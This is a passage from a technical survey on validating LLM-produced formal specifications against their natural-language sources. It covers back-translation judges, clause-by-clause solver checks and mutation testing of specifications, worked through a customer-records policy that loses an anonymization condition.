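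The second reading seems more likely, because the paper's main method scores translations for correctness and accepts those above a threshold. On that reading, back-translation rejected half of the good translations, but only 7% of those it accepted were faulty. The direct judge accepted every good translation, as would a judge that approved everything, and 27% of those it accepted were faulty. Back-translation would then be the safer but less convenient filter, despite its lower F1. If the first reading is right, back-translation missed half of the faulty translations and would be a poor safeguard.

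The headline results of *Mathesis* and claimcheck conflict less directly than they appear to, because the two used different judges more than a year apart, and comparing texts for general similarity is cruder than asking whether they give the same guarantee. *Mathesis* has the advantage that its faulty formulas were real model errors, while most of the faults in claimcheck's benchmark were planted by simple editing rules. Amster and colleagues point out that *Mathesis* has no equivalent of their controls.

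### Asking about each direction

A judge can check whether each text implies the other, as well as whether the two mean the same. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) audited Lean versions of whole textbooks by asking separately whether the formal statement implies the source and whether the source implies the formal statement. If the formal statement does not imply the source, something is missing. The records rule without N does not imply its source, but the source implies it, so the translation is too weak rather than merely different.

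Meek and colleagues put these questions to two judges. One read the Lean statement directly. The other compared the source with a blind back-translation, and was from a different model family than the back-translator to reduce the chance that both would miss the same errors. Two of the researchers then checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with all 10 approvals and 8 of the 10 rejections.

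The most common confirmed fault was a formal statement that covered only part of the source. For example, one textbook definition introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. In another case, a theorem about matrices of any size became seven theorems about sizes one to seven. So omissions are common in practice, and a judge that checks direction can find at least some of them. The hand check covered only the direct judge, so it does not show whether back-translation finds more or fewer omissions.

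Their scoring accepts a formal statement that is strictly stronger than the source, because a more general theorem is usually welcome in mathematics. It would need to change before anyone used it on policies, because it would also accept a translation of the records rule that omitted the court exemption.

### How a back-translator restores what the formula lacks

A back-translation is useful only if it describes the formula as written. If the back-translator has information about the intended meaning, it may add content missing from the formula without indicating that it did so.

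The most obvious way to make a back-translator repeat the source instead of describing the formula is to show it the source. When Amster and colleagues let the back-translator read the requirement, the share of faulty formulas that claimcheck rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while it accepted at least as many faithful ones. This is easy to do by accident. If someone asks a chatbot to formalize a policy and then to explain the formula in plain English in the same conversation, the policy is still in its context, and the explanation may describe the policy better than it describes the formula.

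Names and comments can also reveal the source text to the back-translator. If the weakened rule is called "approved_anonymized_logged", or if a comment above it quotes the policy, the back-translator may well mention anonymization even if the rule no longer requires it. Clover guards against this in one of its tests by changing the function's name to "foo" before GPT-4 rebuilds the code from the contract. Amster and colleagues found a similar leak in an early version of their experiment, where an identifier in claimcheck's prompts recorded how each row had been made. They removed it and reran everything.

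Predicate names are harder to deal with, because the back-translator needs them to understand the formula. If predicate N is labeled "anonymized" but is true whenever the system has deleted the name column, a back-translator that sees only the label will write "anonymized", and the judge will accept it. A round trip will also miss the error, because both formulas use the same predicate. A back-translator that has the definitions and is asked to describe each condition in terms of them should instead write "with the name column deleted", which a careful reader would question.

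Even when names are neutral and the source is hidden, a model may fill in typical requirements that the specification omits. For example, if it is asked to rebuild the code from the sorting contract that requires only increasing order, it may default to a correct sorting program. That program would match the original, so the check would not reveal the missing requirement. In the legal experiments, models similarly read their own formulas and reported conclusions that a solver could not derive from them.

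Back-translating without a language model would remove the risk. Amrollahi and colleagues note that a rule-based program could do this step in their framework, although they did not test one. A program that prints a fixed phrase for each operator and each predicate cannot add a condition that the formula lacks. For the weakened records rule, it might print "If a record is sent and no court has ordered it, then the transfer is approved and the transfer is logged." The text for longer formulas would be clumsy, and a reader or a judge could easily lose track of deeply nested conditions. Comparing the source with the back-translation one clause at a time, as the Monty system does for assertions about Java programs, may make such text easier to check.

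## Checking the source clause by clause

A clause-by-clause check replaces the general question "is anything missing?" with a specific question about each obligation in the source rule. Fox and colleagues' judges found more omissions in clinical notes when they worked through a list of facts one by one. The check can be more reliable for formal specifications, because once someone has written an obligation as a formula, a solver can decide whether the specification enforces it.

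### The records rule, one obligation at a time

The records policy contains three obligations and one exemption. The obligations are:

- approval: (S ∧ ¬C) → A
- anonymization: (S ∧ ¬C) → N
- logging: (S ∧ ¬C) → L

Each formula includes the court exemption. Someone who formalizes "transfers must be approved" on its own will probably write S → A. The faithful specification fails that test because it allows unapproved court-ordered transfers, and an engineer who trusted the result might delete the exemption.

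To test an obligation, the solver searches for a state that the specification allows and the obligation forbids. If there is none, the specification implies the obligation. Hall and Eiers use the same query to check whether one dialysis requirement is redundant given the others.

Suppose the translation has lost N. The solver finds no state in which the translation allows an unapproved transfer without a court order, so the approval clause passes, and the logging clause passes in the same way. For the anonymization clause, the solver finds a state in which S, A and L are true and C and N are false, meaning that a record is sent approved and logged but with the customer's name still on it. Finding this state by comparing whole rules would require a faithful version of the whole rule, while this check requires only a faithful version of one short clause, which is much easier to write and check.

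When an obligation passes, the solver can also return an "unsat core", the list of rules it needed to rule out a violation. This list shows which rule imposes the condition, so a mention of anonymization in a comment or an unused definition can't be mistaken for a requirement.

An exemption grants permission, so it needs the reverse test, in which the solver searches for a court-ordered transfer that the specification forbids. Without this test, S → (A ∧ N ∧ L) would pass, because it enforces all three obligations, even though it also imposes them on court-ordered transfers. The test has to cover every court-ordered transfer, not just check that one is possible, since even this translation allows one that is approved, anonymized and logged.

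| Translation | Approval | Anonymization | Logging | Court exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "Anonymized" is missing | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| "A and N" becomes "A or N" | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| The trigger covers only email | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| The court exemption is missing | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The arrow runs the wrong way: (A ∧ N ∧ L) → S | fail | fail | fail | pass |

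The reversed formula, (A ∧ N ∧ L) → S, passes the exemption test because it is true whenever a record is sent, with or without a court order. But it also forbids two harmless states in which no record is sent. The solver can catch this excess strength by also checking whether the three obligations together imply the specification.

These queries must not include added assumptions, because they can exclude the state the solver is searching for. A self-contradictory specification allows no states, so it passes all three obligations but fails the exemption test.

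### Testing against rules that people already trust

The test is most convincing when trusted formulas for the clauses already exist. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which translates driving instructions into LTL and compares the result with "base rules" formalized in advance. The comparison, called language inclusion, is a temporal version of the entailment test. It checks that the base rule allows every run that the generated formula allows. If the formula fails, the tool extracts a counterexample, one model explains it, and another revises the formula.

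Li and colleagues tested AutoSafeLTL on 50 navigation tasks and one base rule. Before the checks, 98% of the formulas violated the rule. Afterwards none did, partly because the tool never outputs a formula that fails. Within the limit of 25 rounds, it produced formulas for 36 tasks and nothing for the other 14. Li and colleagues attribute the missing outputs to unstable software and to tasks that had no compliant formula.

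A formula can comply with a base rule and still omit part of the instruction. In the paper's worked example, the car must first go straight for 200 metres. The first draft requires this with ◇p, where p stands for driving the 200 metres. The final formula contains ◇p ∨ □¬p instead, which means that the car either drives the 200 metres at some point or never does. That is true of every possible run, so the formula no longer requires the car to drive the 200 metres. The change can't have helped the formula comply with the base rule either, because weakening a formula only allows more runs. Li and colleagues report that 88% of outputs were consistent with their instructions, but checking inclusion in the base rule can't detect this kind of loss. Testing the final formula against each step of the instruction would have caught it.

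The clauses and the specification also need to share a vocabulary. AutoSafeLTL has a model match the names in each formula to those in the base rule, but in the example the rule still uses "right_turn" while the formula uses "right_turn_Maple_St", which the checker treats as unrelated. The final formula as printed doesn't imply the printed base rule. A run in which the car never drives or turns can satisfy the formula, but the rule would then require the car to be arriving at its destination at every moment. Either the paper misprints one of the formulas, or the tool checked different ones.

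### Translating in pieces and joining them with a program

A clause can also go missing when a model combines correct pieces into one formula. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) describes SYNTHTL, in which an ordinary program combines the pieces instead. A language model replaces phrases in the source with labels and translates the resulting sentence. It then repeats the process within each phrase until the pieces are simple. The program builds the full formula by replacing each label with its phrase's translation.

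SYNTHTL rejects any formula that doesn't use all of its labels. If "approved", "anonymized" and "logged" each have a label, it automatically discards a translation that uses only two of them. This check doesn't help if the model never gave "anonymized" a label, so a person inspects both how the model split each phrase and how it translated the pieces.

Mendoza and colleagues used SYNTHTL on three documents specifying parts of the Arm AMBA AHB bus, a widely used protocol for communication inside chips. The documents are 268 to 643 words long, whereas most earlier tests used single sentences. SYNTHTL produced a correct specification for each document with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it needed a lot of human help. For the longest document, the GPT-4 run required 117 inspections, and the person corrected 25 formulas and 12 splits in a tree that ended up with 61 pieces. The corrected formulas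 averaged 2.5% of the length of the full specification. The alternatives that GPT-4 generated for this document could combine into about 600 million different specifications, so reading the pieces separately also avoids a huge number of comparisons.

An earlier tool, nl2spec, has a language model combine the pieces. It failed in all six cases, although the researchers gave it correct pieces at the start and larger correct pieces after each failure. Current models would probably do better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a program that substitutes formulas for labels can't leave out a piece.

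The study assumed a reviewer who always recognizes a faulty piece and can supply the right one. It therefore measures how much a person has to review and correct, not how many omissions a real reviewer would catch.

SYNTHTL can also check candidate specifications against the hardware design. If the design satisfies several, SYNTHTL returns the most restrictive by default, which counteracts the usual bias toward weak specifications. But if the design violates the source rule, the correct candidate will fail the check, and SYNTHTL may return a weaker one if the reviewer accepted both as reasonable readings of the rule.

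### Matching clauses with a judge

Often there are no trusted formulas for the clauses, so a language model has to compare the clauses themselves in English. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which does this for statements about what a Java method should do. Monty generates five candidate formulas and, like claimcheck, translates each back into English. A judge then checks whether the back-translation includes every clause of the source and whether it adds any.

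The judge gives a score from −1 (complete conflict) to 1 (full agreement). Monty averages eight scores and rejects candidates below 0.6. It also runs the candidates on generated test inputs. If the best candidate that holds on the code and the best one that doesn't both remain, Monty shows the user a case where they differ and asks which result is right.

One source sentence concerns inserting an element into a list at a valid position. One candidate covered only positions below the list's current length, which excludes insertion at the end. The judge detected this narrower trigger, and the candidate's average score of 0.525 was too low to pass. Another candidate scored a perfect 1.0 even though it fails when the inserted element is null.

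Liu and colleagues evaluated Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. The table compares how often the first answers were correct with how often Monty's answers were correct. GPT-oss and Qwen2.5-Coder are open models, and Qwen2.5-Coder is the smaller.

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-oss, first answer | GPT-oss with Monty | Qwen2.5-Coder, first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder with Monty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
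| Descriptions written by a model | 416 | 85.3% | 92.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| Descriptions written by a person | 39 | 74.4% | 86.8% | 64.1% | 85.2% |
| Deliberately faulty code | 20 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Deliberately wrong statements | 66 | 54.5% | 61.3% | 16.7% | 22.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from withholding answers. On the 416 main tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first answer was right 312 times and wrong 104 times. With Monty, the model was right 315 times, wrong about 29 times, and gave no answer about 72 times. For a safety rule, an obviously missing translation is better than a wrong one that may go unnoticed.

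The deliberately wrong statements are the most worrying case, because a correct translation has to preserve a statement that is false of the code, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward statements that look valid. With Qwen2.5-Coder, 17 of the 22 answers that Monty returned were wrong.

The clause comparison probably accounts for only part of Monty's gains. When the researchers filtered Qwen2.5-Coder's candidates for the main tasks using only the 0.6 threshold, 79.9% of those that passed were correct, compared with 75.0% of first answers. The rest of the increase to 91.6% presumably comes from choosing among five candidates and from compiling and testing them.

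Liu and colleagues also compared ways of scoring GPT-oss's candidates. They measured each by AUC, the chance that a correct candidate scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The clause comparison scored 0.659 overall, ahead of judging the formula directly (0.622) and asking whether the back-translation is equivalent to the source (0.610). On the descriptions written by people, a test of whether each text implies the other scored 0.737, against 0.664 for the clause comparison. The clause comparison also relies on information about the surrounding code, and scored 0.618 without it.

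Stronger models leave less room for improvement. On a sample of 96 tasks, Monty raised the share of correct answers from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5, but only from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Monty's scoring instructions are also rather lenient for safety rules. They suggest 0.5 for a translation that omits a significant component or weakens a constraint, so a judge that scores only slightly higher will pass a translation with a missing condition. They also tell the judge to ignore fine details. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) is stricter. It grades each condition and conclusion separately and fails the whole translation for a single serious mismatch, such as a weakened conclusion.

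That judge is based on LeanScorer, the item-by-item method of Yu and colleagues. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) compared LeanScorer with an ordinary judge, running both on DeepSeek-V3.2. LeanScorer's precision was 95.6%, compared with 86.2% for the ordinary judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, LeanScorer's agreement with human experts was 0.77 and the ordinary judge's was 0.60. This is better evidence for separate verdicts than Monty's overall results, because both judges used the same model and there were no compilers or test inputs that could have contributed to the difference.

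### Using the clause list for tests and audits

A list of clauses can also show where a specification went wrong. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, which splits a description into single requirements and links every test to the requirements it checks. In one example, a function must return the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. The first specification accepted the wrong element for the list [1, 2], where both numbers occur once. The failed test was linked to the tie-breaking requirement, so the model could repair that clause without changing the others.

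With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen raised the score on a specification-writing benchmark from 59.0% to 86.6%. A version that generated tests but didn't split the description or link failures to requirements reached 73.8%. With a smaller Qwen model, that version scored lower than a single attempt (20.9% compared with 29.3%), while the full method reached 50.3%. A failed test seems to help a weak model little unless the model is also told which requirement the test concerns.

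Amazon's policy product also checks the source clause by clause. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, its "fidelity report" breaks the document into numbered statements and counts the rules and variables that each one supports. AWS advises users to look for statements with no rules and no variables, because the policy has probably missed them.

This advice could miss the loss of N. If the policy still has a variable called "anonymized", the statement about anonymization has one variable and no rules, so it wouldn't match AWS's description. The product also flags variables that no rule uses, but AWS recommends deleting them because they interfere with translation. Deleting "anonymized" would remove the last trace of the lost condition from the policy. AWS also tells users to check the policy against the document for missing rules, and unused variables are a good place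 to start.

*SatIR* (2026), which matches patients with clinical trials, checks each translated requirement for missing qualifiers. After several failed attempts to translate a requirement, it may weaken or skip it, but it records that it has done so. A reviewer can then see where the result may be too weak.

### When the list is wrong

All of these checks depend on a correct list. If the model that splits the records policy overlooks "anonymized", there is no test for anonymization, and the translation without N passes every check. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* reduces this risk by having the judge copy the conditions and conclusions from the source word for word. An ordinary program could then highlight any words in the source that appear in no item, and a person could decide whether they matter.

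Rewriting the source first makes such losses harder to find. For complicated documents, AWS suggests having a language model turn the text into if-then rules and uploading the rules as the source document. The fidelity report then compares the policy with the rewritten rules, so it can't reveal a condition that was lost in the rewriting. AWS does tell users to review the rewritten text against the original, and it suggests a prompt with instructions to preserve every condition and exception and to quote or paraphrase the source of each rule.

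The same prompt includes an instruction to label rules that the model inferred rather than found in the document. These need separate review because the document may have no sentence to compare them with. If a contract relies on an unwritten shared assumption, a list copied from its text will omit that assumption.

A clause may be complete and still mean little without definitions from other sections. *Aria* (2025), which translates mathematics into Lean, retrieves the formal definitions of the terms in a statement before judging its parts. SYNTHTL similarly searches the rest of the document for relevant context before translating a phrase. For the records policy, the check on N should include the definition of "anonymized", or it will accept a variable that is true whenever the name column is gone.

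Some requirements, such as "each transfer needs its own approval", lose meaning when a model splits them. Item-by-item judging can also raise false alarms. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* found that LeanScorer sometimes rejected a correct translation because the formula expressed one source condition as several dependent conditions.

Finally, the model may misread the same clause twice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* maps every requirement to a rule and every rule to a requirement, but acknowledges that its translator and judge use the same model, so an error they share produces no disagreement. Using different models for the specification and the clause tests should make shared errors less likely. Hall and Eiers translate each requirement five times and compare the results with a solver, which could expose clauses the model reads inconsistently. Neither precaution helps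 if every attempt makes the same mistake, such as taking "anonymized" to mean only that names have been removed.

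## Mutation testing of specifications

In mutation testing, engineers make many copies of a program or specification, each with one small deliberate change, and look for changes that no check detects. This method doesn't need a clause list, which works only if its author noticed every clause.

Researchers use mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of a program or specification, for three purposes. They introduce a fault into a program to check whether it still satisfies its specification. If it does, the specification is missing a requirement. They make a specification stricter to check whether the same program still satisfies it. They also plant errors in specifications to measure how many a reviewer or judge finds.

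### A gateway with one check removed

Suppose the company sends every customer record through a gateway. The gateway releases a record if a court has ordered the transfer, or if the transfer is approved, anonymized and logged. The translated rule omits N and reads (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L). The gateway does more than this rule requires, so the verifier proves that the gateway complies.

A mutation tool then changes one thing in the gateway at a time and runs the verifier on each version.

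| Change to the gateway | Result with the faithful rule | Result with the rule without N |
|---|---|---|
| Approval check removed | fails | fails |
| Anonymization check removed | fails | verifies |
| Logging check removed | fails | fails |
| Court exemption removed | verifies | verifies |
| Same checks in a different order | verifies | verifies |

The second row reveals the lost condition. The mutant sends out customers' names, but the verifier still proves that it complies, so the rule must be too weak.

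The last two mutants also survive, but they would survive under the faithful rule too. The records rule only forbids transfers, so a gateway can't break it by sending fewer records, or even none. A gateway without the court exemption therefore complies, even though it blocks transfers that the company is entitled to make.

Suppose the gateway never had an anonymization check. The rule without N still verifies, but there is no anonymization check for a mutant to remove. Removing either of the other checks makes verification fail, so the rule appears to have passed the test. The method compares the specification with the program, not with the source rule, so it can find a lost condition only if the program still implements it. This is a serious limit when one model writes both the rule and the gateway, because a single misreading can remove the condition from both.

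A bad definition of "anonymized" that the rule and the gateway share escapes in the same way.

### Five weak specifications in Dafny programs

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that mutates programs written in Dafny. It has 40 mutation operators, each a rule for making one kind of change. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages and make changes such as replacing "less than" with "at most" or deleting a statement. The researchers derived the other ten from 1,475 changes to Dafny projects that looked like bug fixes. These operators reverse the fixes, for example by using the wrong variable or swapping two arguments.

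MutDafny produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. About 65% failed verification and 26% survived, while nearly all the rest were invalid programs. Of the survivors, 11,035 were in methods with a postcondition. These were too many to read, so the researchers picked 24 programs at random and examined all 284 such survivors in them. They found five weak specifications, one for every 241 lines of code in the sample.

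One specification covered a method that inserts a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that inserts nothing would pass verification. Another required only that the sum of two numbers' common divisors be at least as large as each of those divisors. The other three had the same one-way "if … then" that weakened Lahiri's example about the common elements of two lists, and an empty list satisfied all three.

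All five specifications leave out a crucial guarantee, a kind of error that LLM judges tend to miss. Language models generated four of the five programs for an earlier study, whose researchers inspected them by hand but reported only one of the four weaknesses. Mutation testing can therefore find omissions that human reviewers have overlooked, when the program is correct.

Finding no surviving mutants is weaker evidence, because the result depends on which mutation operators are used. In *DafnyCert* (2026), which builds on MutDafny, two authors inspected methods for which MutDafny left no surviving mutants, looked for behaviour that the specifications still failed to constrain, and designed nine more operators to expose it. The new operators change arithmetic expressions, whole methods, or the contents or order of collections.

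### Survivors that mean nothing

Most of the 284 surviving mutants that Amaral and colleagues read did not point to a weakness. Of these 284, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 came from the five weak specifications, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about the other 50.

A mutant that behaves like the original program is an equivalent mutant. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one may continue while the counter is less than 10. Changing the condition to "while the counter is not 10" leaves the behaviour the same, so no specification of the program's behaviour could accept one version and reject the other. No algorithm can recognize equivalent programs in every case, so someone often has to read the code to determine whether a mutant is equivalent.

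Reading the 284 survivors took one person eight hours, or about 1.6 hours for each weak specification found. That is little time to spend on a rule that protects customer records. But at the same rate, reading all 11,035 survivors would take more than 300 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to run the tool on each new component as they write it, which would spread out the work.

A surviving mutant is easier to judge if a tool can find an input on which it differs from the original, because that input proves the two are not equivalent. *DafnyCert* searches for such inputs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses the same idea to build test cases. It takes an input on which a mutant and the correct program give different answers, and counts a specification as too permissive if it accepts the mutant's answer.

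But a difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the specification is weak. A gateway without the court exemption behaves differently from the original, and the faithful records rule still accepts it. The specification may also deliberately allow several answers. Somebody has to decide whether the source rule forbids the difference.

### Changing the specification instead

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) mutates a program's specification and leaves the program unchanged. If the program also satisfies a stricter version of the specification, the original requires less than the program guarantees, and the gap may be a mistake.

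One of IronSpec's operators replaces one variable with another. In the records rule without N, it could change A to N and produce (S ∧ ¬C) → (N ∧ L). IronSpec would then put the new formula through three checks:

1. The solver tests whether the original rule implies the mutant. If it did, every program that satisfies the original would satisfy the mutant too, and IronSpec would discard it as uninformative. Here the original allows a record to go out approved and logged but not anonymized, and the mutant does not, so the mutant stays.
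2. IronSpec discards mutants that make the specification vacuous. This one doesn't.
3. The verifier tries to prove that the gateway meets the mutated rule. The gateway anonymizes and logs every transfer without a court order, so the proof succeeds.

The surviving mutant is not the right rule, because it has lost the approval requirement, but the difference between it and the original formula is useful. Exactly one state satisfies the original and violates the mutant, and the missing condition should have forbidden that state.

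Mutating the specification avoids much of the trouble with equivalent mutants, because a solver can often check automatically whether two logical formulas are equivalent. The same check is usually much harder for two programs. Specifications are also shorter than programs, so there are fewer mutants to check. When several mutants survive, IronSpec arranges them by strength and shows the tester the strongest in each group.

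The approach has the same blind spot as program mutation, since a gateway that never anonymizes anything would fail the third check. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no surviving mutants if the specification and the program are both faulty. In this example, the specification must also still contain the name "anonymized", or the operator has nothing to substitute.

IronSpec can also raise false alarms, because a program may properly do more than its specification requires. Across 14 specifications, the researchers counted 61 surviving mutants and judged 13 to be false positives. The method was less precise on real verified systems, which produced only 25 of the surviving mutants but all 13 false positives. More than half of the 61 came from small examples with known faults.

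Those survivors revealed two real faults. One was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, whose specification allowed a server that always returns an error. The researchers, who didn't know the system, found this fault in one to two hours. The other was in a protocol for Ethereum validators, which help run the Ethereum blockchain. That search took more than three hours on a cluster of 21 servers, because the verifier has to redo the system's entire proof for each surviving candidate.

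### Proofs about single cases

Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification faults in six real systems, eight of them by methods other than mutation testing. A simple scan for inputs and outputs that the specification doesn't constrain led them to five of the faults. Two were in an encryption library from AWS, where a function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification.

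The remaining three came from spec-testing proofs. In these proofs, the tester writes down a concrete case, states whether the specification should allow it, and asks the verifier to prove that it does or doesn't. For example, the tester might claim that the records rule forbids sending a record without a court order if the record is approved and logged but not anonymized. If the specification omits N, the verifier cannot prove this claim.

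A failed proof does not show that the rule is too weak, because the verifier may need more help to prove a true claim. The tester therefore reverses the claim and asks the verifier to prove that the rule allows the transfer. If that proof succeeds, the rule is definitely too weak.

Unlike a mutant, a spec-testing proof does not depend on the program. Its expected answer comes from the tester's understanding of the source, so it would expose the missing N even if the gateway never anonymized anything. But somebody has to think of the case. The researchers wrote 70 of these proofs for their own small examples and detected every fault they had introduced. About 30% of the proofs needed extra steps, averaging 1.7 lines. For the largest systems, writing a full set took up to several days.

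All three faults were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the contents of a blockchain even if some are malicious. The specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. One fault kept the attacker from copying certain signatures out of messages it had received, so the safety proof covered fewer attacks than it should have. The other two allowed participants to send messages with signatures they could not really have had. The faults partly cancelled out, so the safety proof passed. When the researchers corrected the first fault, the proof failed, and they constructed a case in which the system was unsafe.

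All 11 mutants that survived in QBFT's attacker model counted as false positives, because they only restricted the attacker further. But some of them implied that the proof would pass even without an attacker. The researchers therefore suspected that the attacker was already too restricted and wrote proofs to test this.

### Generating the missing condition

After finding a surviving mutant, a tool could try to write the missing condition itself. *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for linear temporal logic (LTL). The method starts with a model of the system and an LTL specification that the model satisfies. It mutates the model and tests each mutant against the specification using a model checker, a program that examines every possible run.

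For each surviving mutant, the method collects runs of the original model and runs that only the mutant can produce. It then looks for an LTL formula that is true of the first group and false of the second, and adds it to the specification. The process repeats until no informative mutant survives.

For the records rule, the mutant's extra runs are those in which a record is released with neither anonymization nor a court order. A suitable formula would be □((S ∧ ¬C) → N), the condition the translation omitted.

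Cordy and colleagues have tested only the first half of this process. The specification of a mine pump controller ruled out about 61% of its mutants, and that of a software framework used at CERN ruled out about 40%. Many mutants survived, but some may be harmless because the researchers only partly filtered out equivalent mutants. They had not yet built the step that generates formulas. They note that existing methods learn only from acceptable runs and need a template for the formula in advance.

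Mutants in this setting can also be harmless without being equivalent to the original. If every run of the mutant is also a run of the original, the mutant satisfies every LTL formula that the original satisfies. Cordy and colleagues call such a mutant "subsumed". The gateway without the court exemption is an example, because it does nothing that the original gateway couldn't do.

Even a working generator would describe the program, not the policy. Suppose the gateway refuses all transfers on Sundays because of maintenance. A mutant without this check would survive, and the generator might add a formula that forbids Sunday transfers. Someone who knows the source rule must therefore judge whether each generated condition belongs in the specification. If the gateway doesn't anonymize records, the generator also has no runs from which to learn that records should be anonymized.

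### Scoring model-written specifications

Benchmarks can partly avoid this dependence on the program by supplying one that people already trust. The score is then the fraction of mutants that the specification rejects.

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of this task called nl2postcond, in which a model reads the description of a Python function and writes a postcondition for it. The researchers used 164 problems with reference solutions and extensive tests. They generated faulty programs with GPT-3.5 rather than by editing the reference solutions. GPT-3.5 first wrote 200 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept those that failed the tests. They then asked for another 200 with deliberate errors. After they removed duplicates, the typical problem had 55 faulty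 programs.

| Request to GPT-4 | Postconditions that are correct | Faulty programs rejected, on average | Postconditions that rejected every faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 63% | 85% | 35% |
| Cover only one aspect of the function | 77% | 52% | 9% |

The average covers only correct postconditions, those that accept the reference solution on all the tests. Asking for simpler postconditions produced correct ones more often, but they caught much less. A developer who measured only correctness would therefore prefer the weaker set. Even with the default request, most postconditions did not catch everything, despite the high average.

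*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) presents FormalBench, which has models write specifications for 700 Java programs. The models work from the code rather than a description, so the score measures how fully they describe what a program does. It doesn't measure whether a translation preserves a policy.

FormalBench reports how often the specifications verify and, for those that do, how many mutants they reject. Both figures are needed, because CodeLlama-34B's verified specifications rejected 100% of the mutants, but only 0.1% of its specifications verified, about one program in 700. With two worked examples in the prompt, 5.3% verified, and the share of mutants rejected fell to 60.3%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest verification rate, 16.6%, and its verified specifications rejected 89.6% of the mutants.

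Le-Cong and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement on 20 specifications. The eight that annotators called complete rejected 91% of mutants on average, and the 12 they called incomplete rejected 77%. The score agrees with human judgement to some extent, but a specification can evidently reject most mutants and still lack something important. Few mutants were equivalent, because the researchers used a filter that removes many of those. They inspected 232 mutants and found only 3 equivalent ones. This can't be compared directly with MutDafny's 157 of 284, which is a share of surviving mutants only.

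*Spec-Harness* (2026) finds a different flaw in FormalBench's score. FormalBench counts a mutant as rejected whenever verification does not succeed, even if the verifier couldn't finish the proof. For a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, a specification that requires nothing scored 0.09, because the verifier could not prove a range check in the mutated code. An exact postcondition scored only 0.94, because 2 of the 33 mutants were equivalent to the original.

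The choice of mutants also affects the result. Endres and colleagues prefer faulty programs written by a model because small edits may not resemble real mistakes. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses both small edits and model-written mutants, and finds that each exposes weaknesses the other misses. Claude 4.5's completeness score was 0.29 without the model-written mutants and 0.21 with them included.

Small edits are useful because they isolate a single condition. A realistic faulty gateway, by contrast, might skip both approval and anonymization. The rule without N would reject it for the missing approval, so the test would not reveal that the rule fails to require anonymization. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) makes the general point that rejecting a mutant shows only that the specification rules out at least one wrong output.

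Because the mutation score is the share of all mutants that a specification rejects, a specification can pass while still missing a condition. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked fixes to real software, requires its specifications to reject at least 80% of mutants. Its developers also reviewed each surviving mutant individually, which was manageable because only 294 of 25,457 survived.

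Some researchers mutate outputs instead of programs. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, takes a correct input and output, changes the output, and checks that the specification rejects the new pair. Scores from this test mostly agreed with human labels on 64 Dafny specifications, but at least three that people had labelled strong turned out to be weak. *SpecRL* uses a language model to propose wrong outputs, aiming for boundary cases that a weak specification might accept.

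This approach suits a company that has records of lawful transfers but no trusted gateway. The company could take a transfer that was approved, anonymized and logged, change "anonymized" to "not anonymized", and check that the formal rule forbids the result. Someone has to confirm that each altered transfer is unlawful, since the same change to a court-ordered transfer would leave it lawful.

### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

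Mutants can also test the people or models that check translations. An organization plants known errors in a batch of specifications, has a reviewer check the batch, and counts how many of the planted errors the reviewer finds. Software teams used this method in the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remained in their programs. The formula is:

estimated real errors = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

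Suppose a company plants 20 errors, and the reviewer finds 8 of them along with 6 real errors. A reviewer who finds 40% of the planted errors probably finds 40% of the real ones, so the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 real errors, of which 9 remain.

This estimate works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the planted ones are easier, the reviewer looks more reliable than they are, and the estimate is too low. For example, if the reviewer finds 40% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, the 6 real errors they found are a fifth of 30, so 24 remain, not the estimated 9.

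Planted errors are probably easier to detect than real ones. Someone who deletes N from a formula may leave the word "anonymized" in the comment above it, and the mismatch reveals the error. A model that misread the policy would probably write a comment that matches its formula. Real errors also include kinds that people wouldn't think to plant.

Endres and colleagues found a similar difference in programs. GPT-4's simpler postconditions rejected 52% of all faulty programs but only 40% of those that GPT-3.5 had produced while trying to write correct code. Endres and colleagues warn that artificial faults may inflate the score. But artificial faults can also make the score too low. Fox and colleagues' fact-checking pipeline flagged a larger share of real omissions than of planted ones, though it also raised more false alarms on the real notes.

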